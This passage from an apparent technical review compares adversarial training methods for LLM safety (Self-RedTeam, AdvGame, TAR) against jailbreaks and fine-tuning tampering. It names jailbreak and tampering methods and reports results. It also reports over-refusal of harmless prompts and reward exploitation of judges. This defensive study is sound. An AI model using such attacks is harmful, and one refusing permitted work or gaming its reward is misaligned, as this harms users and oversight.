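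Liu and colleagues also reward each player for formatting its private reasoning correctly, and the attacker for keeping the seed's intent. One player can gain from these rewards without the other losing, so the full game isn't zero-sum. In an appendix, they treat the extra rewards as constraints on the policies and claim that the theorem then applies "verbatim". But one constraint forbids the defender from refusing benign prompts, which rules out the defender used in step 3 of the proof. A defender that refused harmful prompts and answered benign ones harmlessly could replace it, but the proof would then have to assume that such a defender exists.

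### Giving each player its own reward

*Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues, 2026) argues that a zero-sum reward makes the attacker's task too easy. An attacker rewarded only for lowering the defender's score could succeed by making it produce gibberish. The paper's method, AdvGame, uses separate models for the attacker and defender. The defender should comply with benign requests and "deflect" harmful ones by offering safe information on a related subject. A bare refusal counts as a poor deflection.

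AdvGame therefore swaps the two criteria for the attacker. On harmful seeds, the judge rewards the defender for deflecting and the attacker for getting the defender to comply. On benign seeds, it rewards the defender for complying and the attacker for getting it to deflect. Suppose the scores for three responses to a harmful request are as follows:

| Response | Defender | Zero-sum attacker | AdvGame attacker |
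|---|---|---|---|
| Safe, related information | 9 | −9 | 0 |
| Gibberish | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Harmful instructions | 0 | 0 | 9 |

The zero-sum attacker is rewarded equally for eliciting gibberish and harmful instructions, while AdvGame's attacker is rewarded only for the harmful instructions. For readable responses, the players' rewards are still almost directly opposed, because the judge's instructions define deflection as the opposite of compliance. The separate reward mainly stops the attacker from winning easily by eliciting gibberish.

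The objection is weaker against Self-RedTeam's labels. Gibberish in response to a benign prompt would probably count as a harmless answer, so the defender would get the full reward and the attacker would gain nothing. But this reward does not train the defender to write well. To maintain writing quality, Self-RedTeam relies on a penalty for moving away from the original model and an optional loss that trains the model to imitate its own earlier answers.

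### Comparisons instead of scores

AdvGame's judge is also a language model. Paulus and colleagues cite evidence that such judges are poor at scoring single responses accurately but better at choosing between two. The judge therefore sees both responses together, and training uses only its choice. Using comparisons instead of scores also makes it harder for a model to raise its reward by exploiting quirks in the scoring.

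The main version trains on these choices with direct preference optimisation, or DPO. For a response y to a given prompt, let q(y) be its probability under the current model divided by its probability under the original one. If $y_w$ is the winning response and $y_l$ the losing one, the defender's loss is

$$-\log \sigma\Big(\beta \log \frac{q(y_w)}{q(y_l)}\Big), \qquad \sigma(u) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-u}}.$$

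The loss falls when the model makes the winner more likely, or the loser less likely, than the original model did. Before training, the fraction is 1 and the loss is 0.69. If the defender doubles the winner's probability and halves the loser's, the fraction becomes 4, and with the paper's β of 0.1 the loss falls to 0.63. The attacker's loss has the same form but uses pairs of prompts instead of pairs of responses.

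Each round of training has six steps.

1. The attacker writes two prompts from each harmful or benign seed.
2. The judge checks whether each prompt keeps the seed's intent. An unfaithful prompt loses to a faithful one and gets no further.
3. The defender, who sees only the prompt, writes two responses to each one that remains.
4. The judge picks the better response to each prompt by the defender's criterion.
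5. The judge compares the two prompts by the attacker's criterion, using the response that won in step 4. The attacker thus trains against a slightly improved defender. The paper calls this "optimistic", which has nothing to do with how attackers break ties.
6. Both models take a gradient step. The software then updates a running average of each model's parameters, and these averaged models write the text for the next round.

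### Equilibrium or bi-level problem?

Neither method is bi-level in the strict sense, because neither defender anticipates how the best attack would change as the defender changes. Each player's update takes as fixed the text its opponent has just produced, and both papers describe the goal as a Nash equilibrium. The attacker writes first in every round, but that is the order of moves within a game, not the order in which the players commit to their policies.

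The distinction matters less for the zero-sum game, because if that game has an equilibrium, the expected reward is the same whichever player commits first. With separate rewards, a defender that committed first might do better. It could give slightly worse answers to some prompts if that drew the attacker towards prompts the defender handles well. AdvGame doesn't search for such strategies.

Paulus and colleagues claim that their game has exactly one equilibrium because the defender's best response to a prompt doesn't depend on the attacker's policy. This is true only if the defender is given the seed, but AdvGame's defender receives only the prompt. If the attacker writes the same ambiguous chemistry question for harmful and benign seeds, the defender should deflect when most of those seeds are harmful and comply when most are benign, so its best response depends on the attacker. They acknowledge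 that the ideal defender needs the seed, but their uniqueness proof doesn't cover the defender they train.

### Safety, helpfulness and unfamiliar prompts

Paulus and colleagues compared the two methods on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama3.1-8B. They used the published Self-RedTeam model for Qwen and trained one for Llama with the published code. The first six rows give attack success rates, the share of harmful requests that drew a harmful response, so lower is better. In the last two rows, higher is better. PAIR and TAP use a language model to keep rewriting a prompt until it works, and GCG uses the defender's gradients to find attack strings, which are often unreadable.

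| Test | Qwen: original | Self-RedTeam | AdvGame | Llama: original | Self-RedTeam | AdvGame |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench, fixed jailbreaks | 31.6% | 16.8% | 4.7% | 25.0% | 14.9% | 7.4% |
| WildJailbreak | 69.6% | 41.1% | 8.5% | 58.6% | 11.5% | 6.4% |
| DAN | 36.3% | 36.3% | 10.3% | 49.3% | 32.3% | 42.0% |
| PAIR | 45.0% | 37.2% | 7.2% | 42.5% | 23.7% | 9.1% |
| TAP | 48.8% | 40.3% | 10.0% | 49.0% | 34.5% | 12.8% |
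| GCG | 61.6% | 23.4% | 25.3% | 42.8% | 25.3% | 24.4% |
| Benign prompts answered, WildJailbreak | 100.0% | 98.4% | 94.4% | 98.8% | 72.8% | 69.9% |
| Arena-Hard, general helpfulness | 55.5 | 52.2 | 61.3 | 33.6 | 13.6 | 41.0 |

AdvGame did much better against PAIR and TAP, neither of which it used in training. It had no clear advantage against GCG, which produces unreadable strings unlike anything AdvGame's attacker learned to write. On Llama, it did worse than Self-RedTeam against DAN, a collection of prompts that ask the model to adopt an unrestricted persona. Robustness to prompts therefore transfers best when the new attack resembles the training attacks, as with images.

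AdvGame also made Llama refuse many more harmless requests that look like jailbreaks. Another version, which trains on separate scores instead of comparisons, held GCG's success rate to 9.4% on Llama but answered only 45.6% of these harmless requests. Part of its apparent robustness therefore probably comes from refusing too readily.

Liu and colleagues tested Self-RedTeam on five models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. On Qwen2.5-14B, it lowered the success rate of WildJailbreak attacks from 74.2% to 37.2%. The model answered 96.9% of benign prompts that resemble jailbreaks, down from 99.2%. Its score on AlpacaEval 2, a test of general helpfulness, rose from 36.91 to 38.09, but Llama3.1-8B's score on the same test fell from 24.74 to 21.41.

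Self-RedTeam's most useful baseline trains the defender on a fixed set of attacks, with the same imitation loss. The table gives success rates for the baseline, then for Self-RedTeam.

| Model | WildJailbreak | HarmBench, fixed jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 56.6% / 48.9% | 15.9% / 16.1% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 50.5% / 37.2% | 8.4% / 6.4% |
| Llama3.1-8B | 25.9% / 21.4% | 13.7% / 14.4% |

Training against an attacker that adapts helped on WildJailbreak, which also supplied the training seeds, but made little difference on HarmBench. Attacks were more varied under self-play, where no tactic accounted for more than 30% of the attacker's prompts, than against a fixed defender, where 86.3% used the same tactic.

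The gains were also smaller against attacks that unfold over several messages, which Self-RedTeam's single-prompt training doesn't include. One such attack, X-Teaming, succeeded on 80% of requests against the defended Qwen2.5-7B, compared with 88% against the original. The test had only 50 requests, so the difference is four requests. PAIR's success rate fell further, from 30.5% to 18.5%.

### Does the second reward explain AdvGame's lead?

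AdvGame differs from Self-RedTeam in much more than its reward. It uses two models instead of one, compares responses instead of labelling them, and averages parameters over time. Its judges have 32 or 70 billion parameters, whereas Self-RedTeam's has 7 billion. A training run could take up to 48 hours on 16 GPUs, while Self-RedTeam's typically took two to four hours on four GPUs of the same kind.

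Paulus and colleagues removed some of these features one at a time on Qwen2.5-7B. The table gives attack success rates. The version with separate scores also uses a different training algorithm, GRPO, and is the closest to Self-RedTeam.

| Version | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full AdvGame | 4.7% | 8.5% | 10.3% |
| Attacker that doesn't learn to jailbreak | 5.1% | 16.6% | 15.0% |
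| Judge sees one response at a time | 14.1% | 30.8% | 20.7% |
| No averaged models | 19.9% | 49.5% | 25.0% |
| Separate scores, trained with GRPO | 14.9% | 22.3% | 31.7% |
| Self-RedTeam | 16.8% | 41.1% | 36.3% |

Without the averaged models, AdvGame still had separate rewards but did worse than Self-RedTeam on two of the three tests. The GRPO version did better than Self-RedTeam on all three, but it also uses separate models for the two roles. Testing the second reward would require giving the attacker the negative of the defender's reward while keeping the rest of AdvGame unchanged, and none of these experiments does that. The evidence for the averaging and the paired judging is much stronger.

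### When the attacker can retrain the model

Anyone can download an open-weight model and continue training it, and a few steps of fine-tuning on harmful examples can undo its safety training. Robustness to prompts is little help if the attacker can change the model itself. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, trained models against simulated fine-tuning attacks. Their method, TAR, aims to keep a model safe after an attack without making it less useful beforehand. If a(θ) stands for the parameters after attack a, the defender solves

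$$\min_{\theta}\; \lambda_{\text{TR}}\, \mathbb{E}_{a}\big[L_{\text{TR}}(a(\theta))\big] + \lambda_{\text{retain}}\, L_{\text{retain}}(\theta).$$

The first loss measures how unsafe the attacked model is, and the second preserves the original model's general abilities. This setup is much closer to a bi-level problem than either jailbreak game, because the defender releases the parameters first and the attacker starts from them. But the simulated attacker takes a limited number of steps and doesn't find an exact optimum.

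TAR also leaves out how the attacker's update depends on θ. It writes a(θ) as θ plus that update, and treats the update as constant when it computes the gradient. Suppose there is one parameter and each attack step closes a tenth of the gap between θ and the attacker's target. After 50 steps, moving the starting point by 1 moves the end point by only 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.005, but TAR's approximation gives 1. The resulting gradient has the right direction in this example but is far too large. In a deep network, its direction could also be wrong.

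In TAR, the defender's loss differs from the attacker's. The attacker lowers the cross-entropy on harmful text. Earlier work had the defender raise it, which makes the game zero-sum. To keep a model from relearning dangerous knowledge, TAR instead maximises the entropy of the model's predictions after the attack. This entropy is highest when every option is equally likely. To preserve refusals, TAR uses the DPO loss.

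Tamirisa and colleagues compared the first two choices over 750 steps of training. With the zero-sum loss, the defender learned to make the attacker's loss very high for the first few steps of fine-tuning, but the attacker then recovered quickly. With the entropy loss, the defender eventually kept the attacker from making progress at any point in its run. This is better evidence for separate objectives than AdvGame, because the comparison changes the defender's loss without changing the attacker. However, it covers only attacks simulated during training.

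A multiple-choice question suggests why the zero-sum loss might fail. A model that gives the right answer a probability of 0.001 has a cross-entropy of 6.9, compared with 1.39 for a model that gives each of four answers a probability of 0.25. The zero-sum defender therefore does better with the first model. But that model must still be able to distinguish the right answer from the wrong ones to avoid it so reliably, and a little fine-tuning may be enough to make it choose the right answer instead.

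In their own tests, with up to 26 attacks, Tamirisa and colleagues found that TAR withstood hundreds of fine-tuning steps and was far more resistant than earlier safeguards. Some of these attacks had broken earlier versions of TAR, which makes the test more demanding but also means that the team developed TAR with those attacks in mind.

Later evaluations are less favourable. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) found that simple attacks work against both TAR and SEAM, a defence meant to make harmful fine-tuning backfire. *TamperBench* (2026), which tests 21 open-weight models against nine tampering attacks, reports that papers on these defences often claim resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of steps, but that the best withstand only several hundred when other researchers attack them. A limit on steps is also a weak assumption, because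 a real attacker can keep training for longer.

*A Few Steps Further* (2026) examines why defences erode as fine-tuning continues, and *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) increases the scale of the attacks used in training. AntiDote (Sanyal, Ray and Mandal, 2025) applies bi-level adversarial training to the same problem.
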